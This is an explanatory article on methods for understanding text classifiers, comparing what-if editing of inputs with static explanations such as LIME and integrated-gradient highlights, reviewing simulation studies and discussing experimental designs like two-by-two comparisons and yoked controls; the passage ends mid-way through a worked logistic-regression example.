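# Editing inputs to understand a classifier: experiments comparing what-if exploration with static explanations

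## Two ways to learn how a text classifier behaves

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, usually with a probability. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used classifiers that sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. In one example, a guest writes "Don't stay here!", mentions that "My family and I" came for a weekend trip, and complains about rude staff and a dusty room. The classifier labels the review fake, with a probability of 96.8%.

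The label alone gives a reader little idea of what the classifier will do with the next review, or with the same review if the guest had written "we" instead of "My family and I". A review site that deletes suspected fakes would want to know whether it will also delete honest reviews that mention the guest's family. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that explanations are needed when nobody can state a system's goals completely. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a notion of fairness may be too abstract to write into code.

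Such worries can remain even when a classifier is accurate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. It relied on words such as "Posting", which has no connection with either subject. The word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone could have guessed where the classifier would fail from its reliance on "Posting", but not from its accuracy alone.

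A person can learn how a text classifier behaves by reading a static explanation, which is a fixed account of a prediction prepared by software. An example is a copy of the review with the influential words highlighted. The person can also change the text and see what happens to the output, which is called what-if exploration.

### Simulation as a test of understanding

Comparing the two requires a measure of what a person has learned. The usual measure is simulation, in which the person predicts the model's output for given inputs and the score is the share of predictions that match. The model's output counts as correct even when the model is wrong, so a participant who answers "genuine" for a genuine review fails the item if the classifier calls it fake.

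Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two forms of the task. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input, the output and an explanation, and says what must change for the model to give a different, desired output. They allow for "related variants", one of which has since become the standard meaning of counterfactual simulation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed people an input with its known output and asked them to predict the output for a version the researchers had changed. They preferred this to asking people to make their own edits because it was easier to run at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation in the same sense, and measures an explanation's effect by having a predictor answer once without it and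 once with it.

The change of definition matters for experiments on editing. In the 2017 version of the task, a person has to find an edit that changes the output, which is much closer to what participants in these experiments do than predicting the result of someone else's edit.

In forward simulation, an explanation may reveal the answer if participants can still see it while predicting the output for the same text. Some explanations even include the predicted probability. When this leakage happens, a high score shows only that participants can read the explanation, not that they understand the classifier. Hase and Bansal avoided leakage in their forward test by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another.

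### How words come to be highlighted

Most highlighted text is based on a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input, here each word, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Software typically colors a word by the class it favors and shades it by the size of its score. In the hotel review, "My" and "family" have the color for fake.

Attributions can be local or global. A local attribution explains one prediction, such as the rejection of a loan application. A global attribution describes the model's behavior across many inputs, for instance by listing the words that most strongly favor each class. A word can matter a lot in one review and hardly at all across the whole collection of reviews, or the reverse.

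LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, produces local explanations by deleting words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) sets out the steps for text. LIME draws a random number of the distinct words in the document, removes every occurrence of them, and records the classifier's output on what remains. After many repetitions it fits a linear model, with one weight per word, to the recorded outputs. The fit makes the following sum small:

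Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z runs over the altered texts, f(z) is the classifier's probability, g(z) is the linear model's estimate, and π(z) is a proximity weight that shrinks as the altered text differs more from the original. The fitted linear model's weights are the explanation, and a cap on the number of words keeps it short enough to read. Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same text can highlight different words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes this instability as well documented.

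LIME in effect automates what-if exploration. Ribeiro and colleagues report a timing for explanations built from 5,000 altered samples each, far more than any person would try. But the reader sees only a summary, not the individual deletions or the classifier's outputs for them.

Integrated gradients works differently and requires access to the model's gradients. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a gradient measures how fast the output changes as one of those numbers changes. The gradient at the actual input can be misleading because the output may have leveled off there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although only x could have raised the output.

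Their remedy is to start from a neutral baseline, for text an embedding of all zeros, and move in a straight line to the real input, accumulating gradients on the way. For the i-th number in the input x, with baseline x′ and model F, the score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the small example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance traveled, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the total change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. A word's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

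A linear model's coefficients can be read directly from the model. A logistic regression on word counts gives each word a fixed weight, multiplies that weight by the word's count in the text, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. The products are a local explanation of the prediction for one review, and the sorted list of weights is a global explanation of the classifier. A neural network has no such list, but researchers can train a student model, a simpler model that copies the network's outputs, and highlight words by the student's coefficients. How well the highlights describe the network depends on how closely the student copies it.

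These methods often disagree. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared the top 10% of words that each of several methods selected in film reviews. LIME and integrated gradients shared 16% of their words, compared with 10% expected from random selection. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, attribute such disagreements to assumptions that readers of a highlighted text rarely see. LIME's scores depend on which altered texts count as close to the original, and integrated gradients' scores depend on the choice of baseline and path. An experiment that finds no benefit from LIME highlights has therefore tested LIME with particular settings, and the result may not apply to highlighting in general.

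### Early results with static explanations

Interest in letting people edit inputs grew out of two disappointing experiments from 2020. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The inputs were census records and short excerpts from film reviews. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output on altered inputs, first without and then with an explanation of its original prediction. The researchers chose the material so that the model was right on half of the inputs and wrong on the rest, so nobody could score well by judging the reviews on their merits.

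They tried five kinds of explanation. Besides LIME there was Anchor, which finds a rule such as "if this word is present, the prediction is almost always positive"; a prototype method, which shows a similar known case; a decision-boundary method, which shows a series of word changes ending in a different prediction; and a composite of all four. On text, average accuracy before any explanation was 62.67%. The changes after explanations, with both kinds of simulation pooled, were small and uncertain:

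| Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | ±9.58 | .834 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | ±9.43 | .704 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | ±9.67 | .421 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | ±13.25 | .756 |
| Composite | +3.80 | ±11.09 | .486 |

No method definitively improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on text. LIME did raise accuracy on the census records by 11.25 points, and the prototype method raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.53 points across text and census data combined. The margins in the table are wide enough that the study could have missed a useful effect. For LIME on text, they run from a loss of more than eight points to a gain of more than ten. Still, the results don't justify confidence that these explanations help much with text. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that explanations participants rated higher went with more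 correct predictions.

One example shows how static explanations can fail to prepare readers for a model's response to edited text. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but rated the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. Only 7 of the 13 predictions people made after seeing an explanation were right. Anchor's rule consisted of the word "bittersweet", which the altered version no longer contained. LIME had given small weights to all three of the words that were replaced, so its output gave readers no reason to expect a different rating. An attribution scores only the words in the original sentence, so it contains no information about "teary" or "devoid". Someone who could type "teary" into the original sentence would have seen immediately whether that word changed the rating.

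Pruthi and colleagues split thirty crowdworkers into three groups and showed each worker 60 film reviews. For 40 reviews, workers saw the model's predictions and highlighted words. For the other 20, they guessed the model's output without highlights. Because the model was right 93.5% of the time, the researchers chose reviews so that half were ones it had misclassified. One group saw LIME highlights, one saw words with high attention (weights the network assigns to words as it processes them), and one saw words picked at random. On average, the LIME group guessed 68% of the outputs correctly, the attention group 69% and the random group 75%.

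The random group's lead means little, because the groups were tiny and none of the differences was statistically significant (p = .35 for random against LIME, .14 for random against attention and .87 for LIME against attention). The experiment also had no group that saw no highlights, so it cannot show whether highlighting itself helped or hurt. In the same paper, however, Pruthi and colleagues trained student models on a thousand or more reviews and found that attention highlights reliably improved how well the students copied the original model. The highlights evidently carried usable information that people with 40 examples did not manage to extract. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that a few fixed examples were too little to go on, and suggested studies in which "people could query the model on inputs of their choice" to test their own hypotheses.

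Simulation studies have continued since, though the predictors are no longer always people. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) again asked people to predict classifiers' outputs, but showed them the explanation as they answered, which risks leakage. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and large language models as predictors, and tested explanations that a model writes about itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained a separate model to replace the human predictor. Such substitutes are used mainly because of cost. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make its predictions without using the explanation. Its score would then be weak evidence of what a person could learn from the explanation.

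### Changing the input and watching the output

The crowdworkers lacked query access, the ability to submit inputs of one's choice to a model and see its outputs. In the hotel review, a simple example of such access, someone changed "The rooms looked nice" to "The rooms were nice", and the interface reported that the classifier's confidence fell by 1.3%, to 96.8%. Highlighting "looked" could not have revealed even this small effect, because it depends on the replacement the editor chose.

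Software for this kind of exploration already existed. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presented a program from Google Research in which a user selects a record, changes one of its values, reruns the model and compares the outputs. In the main example, the model predicts from a person's census record whether their income is high. The tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works with almost any model, and it supports both local tasks (one record) and global ones (patterns across a dataset). Wexler and colleagues concluded that exploring hypotheticals is a powerful way to understand a model. In their usability studies, workshops and accounts of real use, people discovered surprising things about systems they had already analyzed by other means, but there was no comparison group that worked from static explanations alone.

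The Language Interpretability Tool did the same for text and placed attributions beside the editing box. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) work through the review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which their model correctly classed as negative. The attributions highlighted "not" and "ultimate" as important. Deleting "not" turned the prediction strongly positive. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" gave "It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie" and a mildly positive score. These edits tested whether the highlighted words mattered and gave some evidence of how the model handles negation. The program, now called the Learning Interpretability Tool, also accepts images and tables, and PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page includes examples for debugging prompts for generative models.

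### Two questions that are easy to confuse

If a program offers both highlights and editing, either one may be the reason a user understands the classifier better, so an experimenter has to separate their effects.

An experiment can test whether editing teaches more than a static explanation by comparing people who can only edit with people who can only see highlights. Either group could plausibly learn more. People who edit can try substitutions, test combinations of words and follow up on surprising results, none of which a fixed set of highlights allows. But with a few minutes per review, they try only a handful of changes, perhaps badly chosen, while LIME summarizes the effects of hundreds or thousands.

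Arora and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who can already edit the input. All participants could edit, and only some also saw highlights, so the results cannot show whether editing teaches more than reading explanations. These two questions could have different answers. Editing might teach far more than highlights alone, and highlights might still help an editor by suggesting where to start. Or a person who can delete "family" and see the probability change may no longer need the word highlighted.

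## Choosing which groups to compare

Four groups of participants are enough to test whether editing teaches more than a static explanation and whether an explanation helps people who can already edit. Every group studies the same reviews with the classifier's outputs. One group gets nothing more, one also sees highlighted words, one can edit the reviews and watch the output change, and one has both highlights and editing. Everyone then takes the same simulation test without highlights or editing. Researchers call this a two-by-two design because it combines editing or no editing with explanation or no explanation.

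The group with neither tool still has to see the classifier's outputs. If it saw only the reviews, the other groups might do better simply because they had seen what the classifier does.

### What the four averages show

Suppose the groups had the following average accuracies in the test. The numbers are invented.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 55% | 57% |
| Editing | 60% | 61% |

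Each question about the two tools has its own comparison:

| Question | Calculation | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Does an explanation help people who cannot edit? | 57 − 55 | +2 |
| Does editing help people who have no explanation? | 60 − 55 | +5 |
| Does editing teach more than a static explanation? | 60 − 57 | +3 |
| Does an explanation help people who can edit? | 61 − 60 | +1 |
| Does editing help people who have an explanation? | 61 − 57 | +4 |
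| Does the benefit of one tool depend on the other? | (61 − 60) − (57 − 55) | −1 |

The last row is the interaction. If the tools' benefits added up, people with both tools would score 55 + 2 + 5 = 62%. They score 61%, so their benefits overlap slightly. A positive interaction would mean that the tools strengthen each other.

Many papers report a main effect, which is the effect of one tool averaged over people with and without the other. Here the main effect of explanation is 1.5 points, the average of 2 and 1. But it would also be 1.5 if explanations raised accuracy by 6 points for people who could not edit and lowered it by 3 for people who could. Anyone deciding whether to add highlights to an editing tool needs to see the effect for each group separately.

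Interactions are also hard to measure. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each group has 50 people. The 95% margin on a difference between two groups is then about ±3.9 points, so the 3-point lead of editing over highlights would be inconclusive. The margin on the interaction is wider, about ±5.5 points, because it combines the errors of four averages. An experiment would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point lead, and more than 3,100 per group to have the same chance of detecting the 1-point interaction. A finding that two tools "did not interact" therefore usually means the experiment was too small to tell.

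### Missing groups and bundled features

Running four groups is expensive, and most experiments leave some out. Arora and colleagues had no group without editing, so in the invented example they would have only the results of 60 and 61. The 1-point difference would be the same whether editing itself added 20 points or none.

Without the highlights-only group, an experimenter could show that editing helps (60% against 55%) but not that it beats a static explanation, which might have produced 65% with less effort. If the editing-only group were missing instead, comparing 61% with 57% would show that editing helps people who have highlights, but not whether the highlights add anything to editing.

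A group with neither tool is needed to show whether either tool helps, even though nobody proposes to give people neither. Without that group, the results would still show editing ahead of highlights by 60% to 57%. But if people with neither tool would also have scored 60%, that lead would mean that people learned nothing from editing and that the highlights lowered their scores.

A related problem arises when the interactive version differs from the static one in several ways. If people with both tools do 6 points better than people with neither, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from each tool. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) let users change a defendant's details in an interface that also showed highlights and predictions, so their interactive condition can't show what editing does without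 highlights.

However many conditions a study has, at least one must let participants change the input without seeing an explanation if the study is to measure what the explanation adds. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) crossed three types of explanation for an image classifier with four ways of presenting them. Twenty of its 24 participants found counterfactuals, which let them change the input, useful for understanding the classifier's reasoning in general terms. No condition let participants change the input without an explanation, so the study cannot show how much the explanation contributed.

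Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, ran a complete two-by-two experiment, but on a different pair of choices. All 80 participants saw an explanation of a car insurance price that listed how much each detail about the driver and the car had raised or lowered it. Some also got background information on the model and on insurance. Some also got "exploration", which meant buttons for reordering the list and pages showing what the price would have been with other values. The average numbers of correct answers, out of 22, were:

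| | No exploration | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No background information | 14.37 | 14.32 |
| Background information | 15.90 | 15.05 |

Exploration did not raise scores in either row, but it made people more satisfied with the interface. This is evidence about adding exploration to an explanation, not about exploration alone. The feature was also more limited than free editing because it changed one detail at a time and kept the rest of the profile fixed. Bove and colleagues excluded nine people who answered without using the interface. Such exclusions can make randomly assigned groups unequal if one version leads more of its less motivated users to skip the interface, so a careful experimenter would also report the results with everyone included.

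### University admissions: editing against inner workings

The experiment closest to the complete design used an admissions model instead of a text classifier. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) recruited 202 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 199 who passed an attention check. The linear model used a fixed weight for each of 15 attributes to sort applicants to a master's program into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept.

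Cheng and colleagues built four interfaces. The two interactive ones let people change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision. The two static ones let people scroll through a fixed set of applicants (20 in the version that hid the algorithm's inner workings), with equal numbers from each category. One interface of each type was "white-box" and had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. The other two were "black-box" and showed only attributes and decisions. A control group saw a page that listed the attributes but no decisions.

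Users of the black-box static interface saw cases and outputs but could not edit the inputs and had no explanation, so they correspond to the group with neither tool in the two-by-two design. The control group is a fifth group outside that design.

Twelve questions measured understanding. Five asked for the model's decision on an applicant or for the applicant most likely to get in. Four asked which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances, such as raising the verbal or the quantitative score on an admissions test. The other three were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. Even without having learned anything about the model, most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, but they have no such expectations about "Unnamed Attribute 1".

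The control group averaged 4.63 correct answers and took 4.81 minutes. The other groups compare with it as follows:

| Interface | Additional correct answers | Standard error | Additional minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box static | +0.55 | 0.45 | +1.06 |
| White-box static | +1.34 | 0.45 | +2.71 |
| Black-box interactive | +2.31 | 0.45 | +5.23 |
| White-box interactive | +2.87 | 0.44 | +7.07 |

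People who used the black-box static interface, where they browsed 20 applicants and the decisions on them, may have learned nothing that helped them in the quiz. Their gain in understanding is barely larger than its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A gain usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces significantly improved understanding, but their table does not mark this gain as significant.

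The headline results are that interactive interfaces added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes, and white-box interfaces added 1.09 correct answers. The regression behind these figures has a baseline of 4.88 correct answers, between the control group's 4.63 and the black-box static group's 5.18, so it apparently pools those two groups. The 2.06 is then the black-box interactive group's lead over this pool, and the headline figures do not seem to be averages over the four interfaces. Averaging over all four gives smaller effects: interactivity adds about 1.65 correct answers and 4.3 minutes, and showing the inner workings adds about 0.68 correct answers.

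The separate comparisons are more informative. Among people who did not see the inner workings, those who could edit answered 1.76 more questions correctly on average, almost four times the likely standard error. Among people who could edit, those who also saw the inner workings answered 0.56 more correctly, a difference chance could easily explain. The interaction between editing and seeing the inner workings is −0.23, far too small to detect with about 40 people per group.

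The relevant groups for judging whether editing beats a static explanation are black-box interactive (+2.31) and white-box static (+1.34). Editing leads by 0.97 correct answers out of 12. Cheng and colleagues did not test this difference. With groups of about equal size, its standard error would be roughly 0.45, so it would just about reach significance if it were the only comparison. It is reasonable to treat the difference as suggestive evidence for editing.

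That evidence has a serious gap, however, because it is unclear whether participants could still use the interface during the quiz. Cheng and colleagues say that participants explored the interface and then completed a survey, but elsewhere they describe the recorded time as time spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If the interface stayed open, people in the interactive groups could enter an applicant's attributes and read off the decision, or try two changes and see which helped more. This leakage would favor the interactive groups, because people with a static interface couldn't look up answers in the same way. Bove and colleagues state that their participants answered while using the interface, so a similar caution applies to their study.

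The model was also linear, which made it unusually well suited to study by editing inputs. Raising one attribute in a linear model moves the score in the same direction for every applicant, so a few edits can show how the model generally treats that attribute. By contrast, a text classifier may respond to thousands of words, and a neural network's response to one word can depend on the words around it.

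Interactive interfaces also raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but showing the model's inner workings did not. No interface changed how much people trusted the model. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the interfaces worked better for people with more education or technical knowledge.

### Knowledge tracing: an experiment that leans the other way

*Assessing Post-hoc Explainability of the BKT Algorithm* (Zhou, Sheng and Howley, 2020) compared an interactive explanation with a static one and found no advantage for the interactive one. Both explained Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), which educational software uses to estimate whether a student has mastered a skill. Its four parameters are the probabilities that a student knew the skill at the start, learns it from one exercise, guesses right without knowing it, and slips despite knowing it.

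Suppose a student has a 50% chance of knowing a skill, with a 20% chance of a lucky guess and a 10% chance of a slip. After a correct answer, the probability that the student knew the skill is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If each exercise has a 10% chance of teaching the skill to someone who lacks it, the estimate then rises to about 0.84. The software typically counts the skill as mastered when the estimate reaches 0.95.

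The interactive explanation showed the parameters as vials of liquid that filled a beaker. Users could make an imaginary student answer correctly or incorrectly and watch the estimate change. The static version replaced the interactive parts with a few sentences covering the same concepts. Zhou and colleagues recruited 117 people, dropped 29 who left questions unanswered or failed an attention check, and analyzed 40 in the interactive group and 48 in the static group. They tested everyone on basic probability beforehand and on the algorithm afterwards. Each participant's learning score was the difference between their second test result and the result predicted from their first.

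There was no significant difference between the versions. When Zhou and colleagues added education to the analysis, the static version came out significantly ahead (p = .03). They concluded that learning depended on users' educational background:

| Education | Interactive: learning score (people) | Static: learning score (people) |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 1.86 (6) | 12.00 (5) |
| Some college | −8.25 (14) | −3.46 (9) |
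| Associate degree | −1.88 (4) | 3.95 (6) |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.83 (11) | 0.66 (24) |
| Master's degree | −1.70 (5) | 10.73 (4) |

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The two largest scores come from groups of five and four people, and Zhou and colleagues attribute them to the small sample. Their reported test compares the two versions but doesn't check whether the difference between them varies with education. The static group did better at four of the five education levels and about equally well at the fifth. When the scores in the table are weighted by the number of people, the static group leads by about five points overall. Half of the static group had a bachelor's degree, compared with 11 of the 40 people in the interactive group. An experimenter who expects education to matter can avoid such an imbalance by randomizing separately within each level.

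The interactive version also included a multiple-choice question with feedback. If users of that version had done better, it would have been unclear whether the imaginary student or the extra practice was responsible. The static version had a different advantage, because its text could state what users of the interactive version had to discover. Highlights mark "family" as important, but they do not show that replacing "My family and I" with "we" lowers the probability of "fake". Finding that editing beats highlights therefore does not show that it would beat a well-written description of the same behavior.

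*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, describes the findings on interactive explanations as mixed. The findings may differ partly because researchers held different things constant. Cheng and colleagues set no time limit, and people with interactive interfaces took much longer.

### Extra time and extra examples

In the admissions experiment, the gain in correct answers was nearly proportional to the additional time people spent. The gain per additional minute was 0.52 for the black-box static interface, 0.49 for the white-box static, 0.44 for the black-box interactive and 0.41 for the white-box interactive. These ratios are rough, and they do not prove that time caused the gains, since people may have stayed longer because they were learning. But the results are consistent with the possibility that people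 learn from an interactive interface mainly because it keeps them working with the model for longer.

An experimenter can rule this out by giving every group the same amount of time. For someone deciding whether to put an editing box on a website, though, the added time may be part of the benefit, and a self-paced experiment shows what users would do. A fixed session is better for finding out whether people learn more from a minute of editing than from a minute of reading. But people with a static explanation may finish early and sit idle, so they should have more reviews to study.

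Editors also see more predictions. Someone who makes ten edits to a hotel review sees eleven predictions, while someone who reads the highlighted review sees one. The experimenter can equalize this by showing the reader ten more reviews with their predictions. But reading ten new reviews takes longer than looking at ten small changes to a familiar one, so groups that see the same number of predictions will usually spend different amounts of time. With enough participants, an experimenter could run one comparison group matched on time and another matched on the number of predictions.

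Even then, the groups would see different kinds of outputs. A review and its edited copy may differ by one word, whereas two unrelated reviews differ in so many ways that a reader cannot tell which difference changed the prediction. If editing teaches more than additional reviews do, the reason could be these close comparisons or the fact that people chose the edits themselves.

Explanations can have a similar side effect, since highlights may make people look harder at the text. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that checked for this when people predicted an image classifier's decisions. One group trained with explanations, one without, and one with a map of visually striking areas that contained no information about the classifier. In at least one part of the study, people with the uninformative map predicted the classifier less well than people with no explanation.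 A group with fake highlights is therefore a useful addition to the group with no explanation but a poor replacement for it, because real explanations could outperform fake ones without helping people.

### Yoked controls

A yoked control is a participant who watches the edits another participant made and the classifier's outputs for them. In a text experiment, the software would record each version of a review that an editor submitted, the classifier's output, and the time the editor spent on that version. It would then replay the session to a second person, who could not change anything. Both people would see the same texts and outputs for the same length of time, but only the editor would choose the edits.

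Suppose editors score 60% on the simulation test, people with neither tool score 55%, and yoked participants score 59%. Seeing the edits and their outputs then accounts for four points of the editors' five-point advantage, and choosing the edits accounts for one. A static explanation could provide most of the benefit by listing revealing edits and their outputs. If yoked participants scored 56% instead, a printed list would be a poor substitute for an editing box.

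*Intuitive experimentation in the physical world* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with yoked controls in simulated physics. Participants had to find out which of two pucks was heavier and whether the pucks attracted or repelled each other. Active participants could drag the pucks with a mouse, passive participants watched them move on their own, and each yoked participant watched a replay of one active participant's session. All three groups had 45 seconds with each set of pucks. The difference between active and passive participants combines the benefits of better evidence and of control. Active and yoked participants saw the same evidence, so a difference between them reflects the effect of control.

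A yoked participant may not know why the editor made a change. In a second experiment, Bramley and colleagues gave some yoked participants the same question as the active participant and gave others a different one. On questions about forces, only the yoked participants with a different question did worse than the active participants. In a text experiment, all participants should therefore have the same instructions. If editors are trying to flip the prediction from fake to genuine, the people watching the replay should be told that.

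An editor's session has to exist before anyone can watch it, which complicates random assignment. In the second experiment, Bramley and colleagues made the first 40 participants active and randomly assigned only the next 80, to the two yoked groups. People recruited on different days can differ in ways that affect the results. Once a few sessions are available, an experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each new participant to edit or to watch the latest unwatched session. The analysis should also treat an editor and a watcher as a pair, since a skillful editor gives both better evidence. In the first experiment, the scores of active participants and their yoked partners correlated at .49.

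Other fields have produced useful variants. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* matched partners by their pretest scores so that both began with similar knowledge. *Control over sampling boosts numerical evidence processing in human decisions from experience* showed half of its participants a replay of their own earlier choices, which removes differences between partners. None of these participants reported noticing the replay. However, the samples in that study were numbers, and people would be much more likely to recognize their own edits to a hotel review and remember the results.

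Even with yoking, the two experiences differ. An editor who is unsure about "family" can keep testing the word and move on once the answer is clear. A yoked partner with different doubts sees edits chosen to settle the editor's. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared people who chose their own examples with yoked partners and with people who received examples they had not chosen, and found that the differences depended on the structure of the problem. Part of any advantage for editors may therefore come from seeing edits that fit what they already knew, rather than from choosing the edits. A printed list of edits would lack that fit too, so the yoked score is still a fair guide to how well such a list would work.

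A simpler alternative is a group that watches software make random edits. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface*, a study of learning to use a control device, argues that a random group is the right comparison for testing whether learners need control over their practice. On this view, a yoked group is useful only if people with control do better than the random group, since otherwise there is no advantage to explain.

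For text editing, that rule could miss two effects that cancel out. People may choose uninformative edits but learn more from each one because they made it to test an idea. If editors and the random group both scored 60% and yoked participants scored 57%, poor choices would have lowered editors' scores by three points and control would have raised them by the same amount. The remedy would be to suggest better edits while leaving people free to choose, but researchers wouldn't know to try this without the yoked group.

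## Designing the editing session

An editing session can offer anything from a blank text box to a few menus. The experimenter decides which changes to allow, what participants see after each edit, and when they must stop. A poor test score after editing may therefore result from the design of the session rather than a weakness in what-if exploration.

### Rewriting, deleting or choosing from a menu

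Free rewriting lets participants type anything. They can replace "My family and I" with "we", move a sentence, or test a phrase the researchers never thought of. Arora and colleagues chose this format for their hotel reviews. Typing takes time, though, and people can produce nonsense. When a participant changes six words at once, researchers must also work out afterwards what the participant wanted to learn.

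Deleting words is a quick way to edit a text. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan used deletion with a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. Participants could click any word to remove it, see whether the prediction changed, and click again to restore the word. Each click changes only one word, so the log is easy to read. But participants can't test words that aren't in the text, and a biography with missing words no longer resembles the ones the classifier learned from.

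Menus suit inputs with a few attributes. For predictions about criminal defendants, the same researchers provided radio buttons for gender, drop-down menus for race and type of offense, and sliders for age and the number of prior arrests and convictions. *Interactivity x Explainability* gave people six drop-down menus for editing an image. If each menu held the original attribute and one alternative, an image had 64 versions, few enough for researchers to check them all in advance.

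A text experiment could also use menus, for instance by offering "my family and I", "my husband and I" and "we" at one point in a review. Every version would be grammatical, and all participants would choose from the same edits. But participants would also learn from the menu which words are worth testing, which is in effect part of an explanation. Menus are therefore a poor choice for the editing-only group in a two-by-two design.

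Researchers also learn more about what participants have in mind when participants construct freely. In *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically*, people built their own combinations of features. The paper points out that when people choose between ready-made combinations, it is hard to isolate a preference for any single feature.

### How many edits are possible

A text allows far more edits than a table. The following counts assume a review of 150 different words, a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and a table of seven attributes with five possible values each:

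| Change | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Change one attribute in the table | 28 |
| Change two attributes | 336 |
| Delete one word from the review | 150 |
| Delete two words | 11,175 |
| Delete three words | 551,300 |
| Replace one word | about 1.5 million |
| Replace two words | about 1.1 trillion |

Participants in the hotel-review experiment made 7.5 edits per review on average. That many edits would cover more than a quarter of the possible single changes to the table, but only 5% of the possible single deletions and almost none of the possible replacements.

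With a table, software can compute and display the effect of every change to a single feature. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes such an interface for models that use a fixed set of features. The number of predictions it needs grows only linearly with the number of features, so the display updates essentially in real time as users move a cursor. Software could also compute the effects of the 150 single deletions and shade each word accordingly, but the highlighted text would be a static explanation.

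The raw counts overstate the difficulty, because most replacements make no sense and what someone learns from one review often applies to others. How far it applies depends on the classifier.

### Asking for a guess first

Arora and colleagues had participants guess the classifier's label for each review before showing them the output. Each guess is a forward simulation on a new text, and highlights can't leak the answer because they appear only afterwards. Guessing also gives people a reason to read the review closely, and a wrong guess gives them something to investigate. However, guessing takes time, and it is practice for the final test. If only the editors guess, their advantage may come from that practice, so every group should guess.

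An experimenter could also ask participants to predict, before each edit, whether the probability of "fake" will go up, go down or stay about the same. The answers would measure counterfactual simulation during the session and separate edits that test an idea from edits made in the hope that something will happen. But participants who have to answer a question before every edit will make fewer edits, and they may learn as much from the question as from the output. A yoked group should answer the same question before each replayed edit.

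### Labels, probabilities and confident models

A small logistic regression on word counts, also called a linear bag-of-words model, shows how much depends on the feedback. Suppose it starts from a bias of −0.4 and uses these weights, where positive numbers favor "fake": "my" +0.9, "family" +0.6, "luxury" +0.7 and "bathroom" −0.8. A review that contains each word once has the total

s = −0.4 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 1.0

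This total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "fake" divided by the probability of "genuine". The model converts it into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Deletions have the following effects:

| Edit | Log-odds | Probability of "fake" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 73.1% | Fake |
| Delete "my" | 0.1 | 52.5% | Fake |
| Delete "family" | 0.4 | 59.9% | Fake |
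| Delete "luxury" | 0.3 | 57.4% | Fake |
| Delete "bathroom" | 1.8 | 85.8% | Fake |
| Delete "my" and "family" | −0.5 | 37.8% | Genuine |

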